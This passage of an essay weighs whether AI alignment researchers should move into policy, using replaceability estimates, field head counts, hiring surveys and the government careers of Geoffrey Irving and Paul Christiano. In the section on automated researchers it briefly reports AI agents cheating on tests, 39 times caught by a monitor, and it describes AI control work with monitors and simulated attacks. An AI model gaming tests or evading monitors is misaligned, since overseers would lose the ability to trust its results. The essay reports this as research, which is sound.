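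The two also argued about what would happen if researchers did solve alignment. The policy professional pointed out that companies and governments would still have to adopt the solution, and that in nuclear safety it could take decades for an available remedy to be adopted. Alignment research would be neither necessary nor sufficient to protect against people who deliberately use AI to do harm.

The author relayed a reply from a speaker who was sceptical of policy. The speaker had said that the leading companies do not want to die, so they would gladly adopt a method that provably avoids it, and that a method that cannot convince them is not yet a solution. The professional objected that this assumes everyone sees the danger, trusts the method and has time to discuss it. None of that is likely in a race between companies or during an international crisis, especially if the safe version is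 slower to build. The author admitted relying too heavily on the sceptic's picture.

A third commenter thought it would be easy to get the first developer of human-level AI to use a known alignment solution, but saw a separate problem in making sure that nobody ever builds such a system without one. Research can help with the first problem by making the solution convincing and easy to adopt, but it is hard to see how the second gets solved without governments.

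In May 2023 the author withdrew the post's main conclusion. The author had come to see governance as more tractable and alignment research as less so, and now thought that most people early in their careers should try to contribute to governance, except those with exceptional talent for alignment research or a very strong fit for something else. Charbel's exchange with his critic reached a similar conclusion, that weaker researchers are the better candidates for a move into policy.

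### Short timelines

Charbel believes a catastrophe may be only a few years away and concludes that officials need to hear about it now. A researcher who shares that belief could equally conclude that she must finish her work before dangerous systems arrive.

One reader of the older post suggested treating the arrival of advanced AI as an annual chance that all later work becomes pointless. A 50 per cent chance within 20 years is then about 3.5 per cent a year, and a 50 per cent chance within ten years is about 6.5 per cent a year. The reader applied a 5 per cent annual chance to a career in which productivity grows by 30 per cent a year, up to 100 times its starting level. Losing one year reduced the career's total impact by 6.6 per cent. A year of retraining would therefore make up for the lost impact if it made the person about 7 per cent more productive afterwards.

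The same method can compare a move into policy with staying in research. Let h be the annual chance that advanced AI arrives. Suppose her research needs m years before it affects how companies build AI, and her policy career needs k years before officials act on what she says. The chance of having an effect before advanced AI arrives is then (1 − h)^m for research and (1 − h)^k for policy. Urgency therefore multiplies the threshold for P/R by (1 − h)^(m − k), which depends on the difference between the two delays.

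In the previous section, the threshold for a permanent move was 1.75R. If m is three years and h is 20 per cent, which is an extreme case, the threshold is about 2.7R for a recent graduate who needs five years to gain any influence and 1.0R for a well-known researcher whom a minister would consult within six months. If h is 5 per cent, the graduate's threshold falls to about 1.9R and the senior researcher's rises to about 1.5R. Short timelines therefore strengthen the graduate's case for research and the senior researcher's case for policy. These delays are illustrative, and the same values of r and s are unlikely to fit both people.

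People also disagree about how long it takes to build influence. Charbel notes that governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency in four years. He also argues that a crisis leads to regulation only if people with proposals and personal contacts are already in place. He admits that his own think tank was too slow when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials. If he is right, a researcher who waits for a crisis before moving into policy will arrive too late to use it. But the same episode weakens his case for advocacy, because he concedes that Mythos and the White House meeting that followed may have raised political awareness of AI-assisted hacking more than every campaign group combined.

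### When AI agents do the research

By 2026, AI agents could do some alignment research, which changes what a human researcher is worth. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that agents outperformed human researchers on the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Wen and colleagues also remark that alignment has far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. If so, nobody replaces a researcher who leaves, and r is close to zero. But if agents can take over her project, r could soon be much higher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* announced the result in April 2026 and presented such agents as a possible way for alignment to keep up with increasingly capable models.

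Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. The agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

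They reduced all ten faults. The top-ranked methods also improved scores on tests the agents had never seen, and the gains held when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten faults. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to find a method that beat the best human idea, and they did so on all seven. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the human researchers. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, excluding training runs.

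Chen and colleagues do not treat the human and agent scores as directly comparable. The people submitted an idea once and could not revise it, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. The people also may not have represented the strongest alignment researchers. Headline figures can make the gap look wider than it was. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the distance to a perfect score on average, and the human ideas 20 per cent. The agents' best method was 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. Anthropic's blog carries the same paper under a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The narrower title is more accurate, because every fault in the study already had a test.

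Chen and colleagues found that agents performed about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. This weakens the case that researchers will remain useful by directing agents instead of competing with them. In a further experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The corrected model scored 65 per cent on alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The field may therefore soon lose little when someone who does this kind of work leaves for policy.

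But people had chosen the tests. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) studied agents that create tests for AI systems and found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. The two studies are compatible because agents can search for a high score with little help once a good test exists, but deciding what to test still seems to need a person.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, written at the AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues (2026) explain why that part may stay difficult. Developers cannot safely put a dangerous model in charge of something important to see whether it misbehaves, so they rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests. Someone has to judge what that evidence shows about the model's real behaviour and combine many results that may share the same mistake, and people are bad at both. Training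 agents to satisfy human reviewers could make this worse, because the errors that survive will be the ones reviewers tend to miss.

Humans already check little of AI agents' work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its staff manually review roughly 50 records of agents' work a week, after AI monitors have filtered and summarised them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) warns that the volume of output could overwhelm human oversight long before agents produce anything too difficult for an expert to understand. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and the agents were not trying hard to hide it.

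The effect on R therefore depends on what a researcher does all day. Suppose that half the value of her year comes from improving scores on existing tests and half from designing tests and judging evidence. With r at 0.3, the field loses 0.7R a year when she leaves. If agents can replace 90 per cent of the first half, the loss falls to 0.4R and, with s at 0.6, the threshold for a permanent move drops from 1.75R to 1.0R. But if her judgement also becomes three times as valuable, because far more research now depends on it, the loss rises to 1.1R and the threshold to 2.75R. (R here is the value of her year before automation.)

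P may rise as well, for the same reason. An official who receives a safety case built largely from agents' research needs someone who can find errors that the company's reviewers missed. That makes an alignment researcher more valuable in a government evaluation post, but adds much less to the value of one who drafts general legislation.

Charbel thinks automation should affect career choices because he expects the shortage of people who can build agreement to matter more as agents take over research. "We can automate the research, but not the consensus," he writes. This supports moving into jobs that consist mainly of persuading people. It is a weaker reason to join a think tank and write papers, since he expects AI to speed up that work too.

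## Head counts, surveys and hiring evidence on junior and senior people

Evidence on r and s is thin. It consists of counts of people in the field, surveys of the people who hire them, and figures on how many apply for each place. Most of it comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has close ties to many AI safety organisations.

### How many people work in each field

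The most complete head count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The author searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many of their staff work on safety. The same author's 2022 estimates were 300 for technical work and 100 for non-technical work.

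Non-technical work therefore seems to have grown fivefold in three years, while technical work doubled. Part of the non-technical growth probably comes from a change in what the author counted. Nearly 300 of the non-technical staff in the 2025 list work at organisations that already existed in 2022, and the author's trend line for non-technical staff rises by only about 30 per cent a year.

Readers found both undercounts and overcounts. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley said it had about 18 technical staff, not the ten listed. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge guessed that only a quarter of its 25 listed staff work on risks from advanced AI. One version of the list includes Apart Research twice. A larger problem is that the list covers only safety organisations, and much safety research happens elsewhere. Another group,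 which uses a language model to classify papers, found 954 on frontier AI safety in 2026 and could link only 150 of them to an organisation or funder it tracks. Some of the people who wrote the other 804 could presumably replace a researcher who leaves, which would make r higher than we would estimate from a field of 600.

Few of the 500 non-technical staff work in government. One version of the list has 50 at the European AI Office, 25 at AISI and ten at its American counterpart, CAISI, a total of 85 out of 489. The rest work at think tanks, universities, companies and campaign groups. AISI also appears in the technical list, with another 50 people, so a company researcher who joined one of its evaluation teams would still count as technical.

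There seems to be no comparable count for 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an April 2026 review of the hiring evidence, lists a reliable estimate for the year among the things the field still lacks. If the 2025 trends continued, with technical staff growing 21 per cent a year and other staff 30 per cent, the totals would now be roughly 750 and 650.

Charbel's complaint that American AI governance has 3.6 researchers for every advocate matches a count in a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author, who ran a small advocacy group in Washington, used organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages to sort people by job title, and counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates. The count excludes government employees, everyone who works on technical alignment, and the ten staff of the author's own group, which was running out of money. The list of names is not public,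 so outsiders cannot easily check the count.

The series argues that this ratio should be reversed, and compares it to a building site with one carpenter and five surveyors. Another surveyor would add almost nothing, so one of the five should retrain as a carpenter even if that takes six months. The comparison works if a governance paper is useless until an advocate takes it to a politician. It doesn't fit alignment research nearly as well, because a company can adopt a training method or a monitoring tool without involving a politician. The series proposes moving governance researchers into advocacy but doesn't propose the same for alignment researchers. It also expresses doubt that people who chose a career of solitary reading and writing have the temperament of the best advocates.

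### What a head count says about one more person

Head counts matter to a career choice mainly because of diminishing returns. Under the square-root rule from the earlier example, which treats the two fields as equally valuable at equal size, one more person adds about 1.1 times as much to a group of 500 as to a group of 600. With the 2022 figures of 300 and 100, the ratio would have been 1.7. If those figures were right, the case for policy as the neglected option is now much weaker.

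But the ratio depends on which jobs count as policy. It is about 2.7 against the 85 government posts and 3.3 against the 56 American advocates, although the second figure compares one country's advocates with the whole world's technical staff. In the two-year example, P had to be at least 1.94R. A researcher who took these ratios literally would stay in research if she counted everyone in governance as a future colleague, and leave if she counted only officials.

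A count also leaves out most of what she needs to know. Five hundred people may be too many for one kind of policy work and far too few for another, and the total does not show whether policy is short of applicants or of paid posts. These counts also do not separate doctoral students from heads of teams, so they cannot show whether a field is short of people in general or only of experienced ones. The best evidence on that question comes from employers.

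### The skills that employers say they lack

Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* is the usual source for the claim that AI safety needs policy people more than researchers. The research organisation asked 25 people at a 2024 meeting of effective altruism leaders to rate, from 1 to 7, how valuable it would be to recruit for different skills over the next five years. Leadership and strategy averaged highest, at 6.8, and philosophical training lowest, at 3.0. Government and policy expertise, management and media experience also scored well, while many technical skills scored lower.

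This is weak evidence about alignment research. The question concerned the whole movement, which also works on global health and farm animals, and on average the respondents wanted only 27 per cent of its resources to go to AI. The organisers had also chosen attendees with decisions about branding and funding in mind, which may explain why media skills did so well. A shorter version of the survey went to roughly 100 other organisations and got seven replies.

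The demand for policy expertise is not new. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) surveyed 38 people, most of them from 17 organisations. Government and policy experts scored 23 as a need of the movement as a whole, the highest of any skill, but only 6 as a need of the respondent's own organisation. Machine learning expertise scored 14 and 9 respectively. The low score for policy experts within respondents' own organisations may be because the sample contained no government bodies, which also means the survey cannot show how many policy posts were open.

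For technical teams, the best evidence comes from MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, early 2024) drew on 31 interviews with senior researchers, funders, policy experts and others. It sorted researchers into three types that are still in use. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing line of research, connectors start new lines, and amplifiers manage projects and people.

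MATS repeated the exercise in late 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations said their main bottleneck was a shortage of senior people to supervise others. Each senior person can guide only so many juniors before quality suffers, so employers look for recruits who need almost no guidance. Most demand was still for iterators, but a majority of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments. Interviewees also expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Experienced engineers got more out of AI tools because they could tell when the generated code was badly designed.

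The smaller group of MATS interviewees in governance described a different gap. They said many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy, and they thought people learn this mainly by working in government. Alignment researchers who apply for policy jobs usually fit this description. The runner-up may be a former legislative aide who has never trained a model but knows which committee to call, and who would do most policy jobs at least as well.

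Some jobs need both technical and policy knowledge. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* mentions unpublished data that suggest strong demand for candidates with both, and for people with long political experience. In a forum discussion, a former civil servant argued that an organisation can teach a mathematician to lead but cannot teach a non-technical leader the mathematics. If so, s is low for a researcher in a job that needs both, once she has had time to learn the politics. But the review found almost no public evidence about policy hiring, and the most comprehensive public post it found dated from 2023.

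All these employers also have an interest in the answer. A manager with a vacancy will naturally say that the field lacks the kind of person she wants to hire, when she may simply be offering too little money. MATS trains researchers, so it has reason to find that employers need well-trained ones. The review is less independent of MATS than it looks. Its author, who had been in the field for four months, says that most of its sections rely heavily on material from MATS and from Ryan Kidd, who also guided the 2025 interviews.

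### Applicants and places

Application figures are harder for an employer to bias. MATS (2026) counted about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, and MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* puts a cohort at about 120 fellows with 100 mentors. That gives an acceptance rate of about 5.5 per cent, compared with a third in summer 2022.

Other programmes are about as selective. The Cooperative AI Foundation selected 14 PhD fellows from 240 applications (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 2026). Pivotal, a fellowship for people who want a research or policy career in AI safety, typically accepts around 3 per cent of applicants and says similar programmes accept 1 to 5 per cent.

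Based on these numbers, r is probably high for a junior researcher who only just got in. With 2,200 applicants, the 121st is unlikely to be much worse than the 120th, and may be better because selection is imprecise. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that even the best assessments of candidates correlate only moderately with later performance. The best fellow in a cohort may be much harder to replace.

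The ratios also overstate the number of possible replacements. Many people apply to several programmes, so 18 applications per place means fewer than 18 people per place across the field. According to the review, many fellowships also admit fewer people than they have room for. If a programme would rather leave a place empty than lower its standard, nobody replaces a fellow who drops out, and r for that place is zero despite thousands of applicants.

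Whether a departing researcher gives or receives supervision is a better guide to r than the number of people waiting to enter the field. When a junior leaves for a ministry, her mentor can supervise somebody else, but when a mentor leaves, her juniors need a new supervisor or lose their places. The review projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026, several times the number of technical staff in the 2025 count, so the field has far more beginners than experienced people to guide them.

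Even so, a mentor may be easier to replace than this implies. MATS accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022 but only 27 per cent of those who offered for its winter 2026 cohort, though the people it turned down may not have been good mentors. The review adds that a good research manager need not be an outstanding researcher. An organisation that loses a senior scientist could therefore have a capable manager take over her supervision of other people's projects, but it would have more trouble replacing her judgement about which projects to start.

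The review found 15 to 20 governance fellowships connected to AI safety, and the review's guess is that a few hundred people finish them each year. Here too, most programmes had plenty of applicants, but at least a few took fewer people than they could have. Many of the jobs that follow have further requirements. An American post may require citizenship, a security clearance, a law or policy degree and a home in Washington, while European Union work is mostly in Brussels. A junior researcher who meets all the requirements for a technical post has few rivals, so s can be low for her even though it is high for the average applicant to a policy fellowship.

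### The price of losing a junior or senior hire

Two surveys have asked employers to estimate the value of their staff in money. In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked how much money an organisation would have needed to make up for a typical recent hire being unavailable, to it or anyone else, for three years. The median answer was $250,000 for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one. The mean answers were $1.2 million and $7.6 million, though leaving out one respondent cut the senior mean to $3.6 million.

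It is unclear whether those prices already allow for a replacement. 80,000 Hours thought they did, because it assumed that an employer would pay little to keep someone only slightly better than the alternative. Rethink Priorities later read the same kind of question as making no such allowance. 80,000 Hours also suspected that many people had answered quickly from instinct, and found that several had got one of the harder questions backwards.

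In the 2024 survey, Rethink Priorities asked separately how much money would make up for hiring the second-choice candidate instead of the first, and how much would make up for leaving the post empty. The ratio of the two answers gives an estimate of how replaceable the first-choice candidate is.

| | Junior post | Senior post |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of hiring the second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
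| Average cost of leaving the post empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| Share of the first choice's value that the second would supply | 67% | 69% |

By these averages, a senior hire contributes about five times as much as a junior one, and hiring the second choice instead loses about five times as much, so she is no harder to replace in proportion to what she contributes. A few huge answers can distort averages, but the median answers were similar. The median respondent thought that leaving a post empty would lose five times as much as hiring the second choice for juniors, and four times as much for seniors. The second choice would therefore provide 80 per cent of the first choice's value in a junior post and 75 per cent in a senior one.

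The true shares may be higher, because an employer who leaves a post empty saves a salary, and some respondents may have subtracted that salary from their estimates. If a junior costs $100,000 to employ and everyone subtracted that amount, the second choice would supply 76 per cent of the first's value, not 67. The respondents had half an hour for the whole survey, and two later said they had felt rushed. Most ran organisations that build the effective altruism community, not alignment teams or ministries. The figures are still a useful check on intuition, because people who call a senior researcher irreplaceable are claiming a much lower r than these employers reported for their own senior staff.

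Suppose research and policy employers would give similar answers, so that r and s are both about 0.68. Replaceability then cancels out, and a permanent move is worthwhile whenever P exceeds R. For two years away with the usual return cost, P must exceed about 1.2R. These thresholds are the same for junior and senior people, but a wrong decision about a senior person loses five times as much value.

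### Whether seniority favours research or policy

In practice r and s will differ, and they depend on the post as well as the person. The values below are illustrative, and each threshold is for a permanent move.

| Person and policy post | r | s | P must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior, popular policy fellowship | 0.9 | 0.95 | 2R |
| Junior, technical post with few eligible applicants | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25R |
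| Senior, general policy post | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.5R |
| Senior, head of a technical evaluation team | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.88R |

The senior researcher should be very reluctant to take a general policy post, which an experienced official could fill nearly as well. Leading an evaluation team is a much closer call. Few people can judge whether a difficult experiment shows what its designers think it does, so she is hard to replace both in that role and in research. A minister is also more likely to believe her than to believe a recent graduate, which raises P. Her seniority therefore increases both what research loses and what policy gains if she moves, and which increases more depends on the job.

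When a junior researcher leaves, the field loses more than it seems to at first, because she would have become senior. Respondents to the 2024 survey thought a typical hire would be worth about five times as much to the community over a lifetime as in the job they were hired for. Suppose a graduate would produce one unit of research a year for five years, with replaceability r at 0.9, then five units a year for 15 years, with r at 0.5. If she left permanently, the field would lose half a unit in the first five years and 37.5 units in the next 15, so an estimate based only on her present replaceability would miss nearly all of the loss.

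That calculation assumes she would have become a senior researcher and that nobody else would have become one in her place. If mentors' time is what limits the supply of senior people, the next applicant gets the training she gave up, and the field eventually has about as many senior researchers as it would have had anyway. The field loses far more if she leaves just after the training than if she leaves before it, because the mentor's time has been used and there is one fewer person who can supervise others. A newly independent researcher may have a junior title and salary, but an employer who cannot find anyone able to work unsupervised will struggle to replace her.

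Funders also compete for experienced AI safety people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports the view of an AI governance grantmaker that the opportunity cost of moving an effective senior person into grantmaking is usually huge and may exceed the benefit. The grantmaker thought funders often do better to hire someone young who shares their aims and let them learn. The grantmaker had also started young. Critics complain that the people who fund AI policy work have little experience of advocacy.

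A ministry could use the same approach for work that a bright graduate can learn in a year, such as drafting briefings or following the technical literature. It would not work for a post whose holder has to convince a company's chief scientist that the safety case is wrong.

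## Careers of alignment researchers who entered government or policy

At least three well-known alignment researchers have taken senior government posts since 2023. Geoffrey Irving spent two years at Britain's AISI and then left to start a research organisation. Paul Christiano has stayed at its American counterpart under two presidents. Collin Burns was chosen to direct the American institute but was out within days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, made a similar move as an organisation when it put policy ahead of alignment research.

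Their histories can show how much research fits into a government post and how quickly someone can return to full-time research. They are much weaker evidence of what the field lost, because nobody can know what work Irving would have done if he had stayed at Google DeepMind. All three researchers are also prominent, and a famous researcher can return on terms that a recent graduate would never get. A junior researcher who joined a ministry and never published again would leave little public trace, so the known cases probably make returning look easier than it is.

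Much of what is known about these moves also comes from the people who made them. In Irving's case, most of it comes from two essays he wrote, one after joining AISI and one on leaving, and in both he invites readers to apply for jobs there.

### Geoffrey Irving at AISI

Irving led alignment teams at OpenAI and then at DeepMind. He left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at AISI in April 2024. He spent the months in between on family travel, walking around London and a mathematical side project.

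Irving moved mainly because safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself. In *Why I joined AISI*, he explained that every existing technical approach still had to pass important theoretical or experimental milestones before anyone could rely on it, and that researchers had known about many of these problems for years. He expected good solutions eventually, so he wanted governments to help provide the time. "In the absence of sufficient progress, I need to work on coordination instead," he told Perrigo for a 2024 TIME profile. Slow progress lowers R. It also raises P, because an official who helps delay dangerous systems gives every other alignment researcher longer to finish.

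Irving also thought senior people were scarcer in technical work close to policy than in the safety teams of AI companies. He discussed the decision with many people, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice. However, they were comparing a company safety team with a technical post at a research institute, so their near-agreement is little evidence about whether a researcher should join an ordinary ministry. Irving argued only for moving more people at the margin, and wrote that it would be bad if every technical safety researcher worked close to policy.

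Irving had another, more personal reason. Safety work inside a company also speeds up AI progress, since a better-behaved model is a better product. He believed the benefits outweighed this harm in many cases, but he found the tradeoff uncomfortable to live with every day. If the harm is real, R for a researcher at a company is lower than an estimate based only on her papers.

When he was deciding whether to join AISI, it already had people working on tests of dangerous capabilities, so he asked what would be left for him to do. Someone asked him what he thought, and he filled a whiteboard with topics. He spent most of his first months on safety cases for loss of control, which argue that a model will not escape human oversight. The cases covered models ranging from ones too weak to do serious harm to ones for which misalignment is a real concern.

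In Irving's first few days, officials also asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, safety pledges that AI companies made at an international summit in May 2024. He then went to Seoul with the British delegation. Somebody else at AISI would presumably have checked the wording without him, and nobody can say what that person would have missed. But the opportunity lasted only a few weeks, and if Irving had started in June, he would have had no influence on the text.

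At the start of his two years at AISI, about 80 per cent of his technical advising was narrow work on safety cases, according to his parting essay, *Reflections on AISI*. The other 20 per cent covered everything from statistics to forecasts of AI progress. By the end, only 20 per cent was narrow work, by then on alignment, and 80 per cent was spread across most of the institute's research teams. Even at a government institute that does research, a senior researcher may drift away from her specialism because so many colleagues need her judgement. That probably makes her more useful to officials, but it also makes it harder to return to a specialised project.

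AISI's research on AI control, which tries to keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned, is one of the few parts of Irving's account that can be checked against later events. When the institute started this work, no developer had such defences in place, so its researchers had to simulate them, with one team building a defence and another attacking it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. Irving welcomes the change but does not claim that AISI caused it. He also writes that much of the institute's influence on policy happens behind the scenes, where outsiders cannot check it.

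### Irving's mistake about the cost

When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy. He assumed that most of the research he would want to do needed a developer's models and computing power. In 2026 he called this "a bad take".

He still thinks some research is easiest to do inside a company, such as experiments that need full-scale training or complete access to the internals of the most capable models. But he writes that he was wrong to treat this research as the important part. Company researchers work on what companies are best placed to do, and shared culture and some groupthink narrow the range further. He found far more room for independent research than he had expected.

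If Irving is right, company researchers who are considering a post like his tend to overestimate what they would give up. If a researcher would keep 40 per cent of her research output in a government post, with r at 0.3 and s at 0.6 as before, the formula's threshold for a permanent move falls from 1.75R to 1.35R. This assumes that the runner-up's research there would also be 60 per cent as valuable as hers. Ignoring the runner-up's research would make the fall look larger, but an institute that hires researchers will get some research from whoever takes the job.

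Irving's revised view deserves slightly less weight because he published it as he was leaving to found an independent research organisation. It also applies only to posts like his. As research director and later chief scientist, he had a say over what the institute studied. An adviser in a minister's office who similarly changed her mind about independent research would still have no time to do it.

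### The Alignment Project

AISI's alignment team also ran the Alignment Project, a fund for research outside the institute, which the British government launched in 2025 with £15 million. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. Amazon and Anthropic provided computing power, and the project also offered venture capital to companies with commercial approaches to alignment.

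The Alignment Project's opening budget, worth about $20 million, was large for the field. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, then the biggest philanthropic funder of AI safety and also Transformer's own main funder, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year. The project's budget was still much smaller than the £59 million for Safeguarded AI, another British programme.

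OpenAI later added $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, bringing the total above £27 million. Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million, and the subjects range from cryptography to economics and cognitive science. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes a large pool of proposals that experts had already reviewed. The new money let AISI fund more of them without changing how it selected them.

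If a researcher costs £150,000 a year, including overheads, £27 million pays for 180 years of research. Much of that research might have happened anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic could have spent their contributions on alignment in other ways, and some grant recipients would have found other funding. Suppose only a tenth of the research, or 18 years, was additional, and a tenth of those 18 years would not have happened without Irving. He would then have added 1.8 years of other people's research, close to the two years he spent in government.

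Both one-tenth figures are invented, and a year of an average grant-holder's research is probably worth less than a year of Irving's. His colleagues also ran the project, though he spoke for it as chief scientist. But the example shows that someone who enters government can partly make up for the lost research by enabling other research. A person choosing between jobs should count any research budget she would control or enlarge, though most policy posts come with none.

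### From AISI to Resolution

In May 2026 Irving announced that he would leave AISI for family reasons and move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. In June he launched a non-profit called Sequent. Two weeks later the founders renamed it Resolution after learning that a friend's start-up was already called Sequent.

Irving founded Resolution with two members of AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, and with the leaders of Timaeus, a non-profit that uses advanced mathematics to study how neural networks learn. The founders think AI companies' experiments are unlikely to show, before anyone trains a superintelligence, that it will be safe. Resolution therefore aims to find principled reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well elsewhere. It is pursuing several lines of theory and experiment at once, with heavy use of AI agents, and its founders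 accept that all of these lines could fail.

They had hoped to raise between $100 million and $150 million. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, granted $160 million, of which $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs. Resolution reports that the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The guaranteed $108 million is about nine times what Transformer estimated Coefficient Giving had spent on technical alignment and oversight in the year before the Alignment Project began, though Resolution will presumably spend it over several years.

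Irving's return cost, L in the formula, therefore looks very small. He kept doing research in government, and shortly before he left he co-wrote the AISI paper on why automating alignment is hard. He had also worked with some of his future co-founders, and the founders cite the AISI team's earlier collaboration with Timaeus as a main reason for joining forces. His government post may have put him in a better position to start a large research organisation than another two years at DeepMind would have.

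Few people could repeat this. Resolution plans to recruit experienced researchers and does not currently intend to take on people who need substantial mentoring. Its founders admit that they may worsen the shortage of people able to lead new teams and reduce opportunities for early-career researchers. Someone who left for a ministry after a year of research and wanted to return two years later would need the kind of mentored position that Resolution does not offer.

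AISI lost at least three people to Resolution, including its chief scientist and two named members of the alignment team. The founders also mention "more researchers" from that team but don't say how many. AISI had 50 technical staff in the 2025 head count, so three would be 6 per cent of them, but most of those who left came from one team. Irving, the former chief scientist, remains an adviser to the institute, and in his parting essay he asked experienced research directors to come and do his job.

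These people all stayed in alignment research, so the field as a whole lost nothing when they moved. The British government did lose people who can tell a good safety case from a bad one, and how much that matters depends on who replaces them at AISI.

He may keep some of his influence on policy after the move. The founders chose not to join an AI company partly because they "might need to yell" if they find only obstacles to alignment. British officials will probably listen more closely to a warning from someone who has spent two years advising them than to the same warning from a stranger.

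### Paul Christiano at the American institute

Christiano gave up leading the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a mainly theoretical research organisation he founded in 2021. He had earlier run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. According to his own page in *AI alignment*, he was already advising AISI and sitting on other boards before he joined the American government.

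In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the U.S. AI Safety Institute, were threatening to resign over Paul Christiano's expected appointment. They feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity, and one source alleged that senior officials had rushed him through the hiring process. The report relied on at least two anonymous sources and described no actual resignations. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for some of the work the president had ordered, such as assessing chemical and biological risks. He added that if the appointment did drive out NIST's best scientists, the Commerce Secretary should reconsider what she stood to lose.

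Any estimate of P should account for Kaushik's point. If Christiano's appointment had led two good measurement scientists to resign, the value of their lost work would have to be subtracted from whatever he added. Alignment researchers are more likely than most recruits to prompt such resignations, because many come from a small community that some officials distrust.

Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, named Christiano head of AI safety that April. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he would design and run tests of the most advanced models, above all for abilities that matter to national security, and give guidance on such tests and on ways to reduce the risks they revealed. Very little of this was ARC's kind of research. It was closer to the testing project he had started at ARC,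 which had since become part of METR.

He still worked there in 2026, after the president changed and the organisation was renamed CAISI, but as a senior technical adviser. That year he joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. According to a note in the foundation's announcement, he will take no part in CAISI's work on OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations.

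According to his original job description, his main duty was running model evaluations. The board seat therefore suggests that by 2026 his government post no longer depended on the skill the institute had hired him for, or that the institute was willing to do without it. He can still advise on standards and research methods. Multiplying his value in 2024 by the number of years he has stayed would be a mistake when estimating P, because the job changed.

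The recusal also removes a scarce evaluator from a small institute in return for scrutiny inside one company. That exchange may well be worthwhile, because the committee oversees safety practices across all of OpenAI, and Christiano can challenge decisions there that a government adviser might never hear about. But he has moved from one kind of oversight to another and has not returned to ARC, which he founded.

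ARC has survived without Christiano. In June 2026 Resolution's founders called it an excellent institution that was scaling up. ARC mainly works on heuristic arguments, which aim to explain mathematically why a neural network behaves as it does without a complete proof. The founders wanted to build on this work, among other areas, and noted that it had been producing new conjectures for specialists in complexity theory. METR, which grew out of the testing project, had also become a leading evaluator of AI systems without Christiano in charge.

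This is mild evidence that r for a founder is higher than admirers suppose, since ARC kept its purpose and its ability to grow. But money for AI safety was increasing generally, so ARC might have grown faster with Christiano, and an organisation can expand while producing fewer important ideas. Theory depends heavily on a few people choosing the right problem. If Christiano would have found a better problem in 2025, that would not be visible in ARC's growth.

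### Collin Burns and the directors of CAISI

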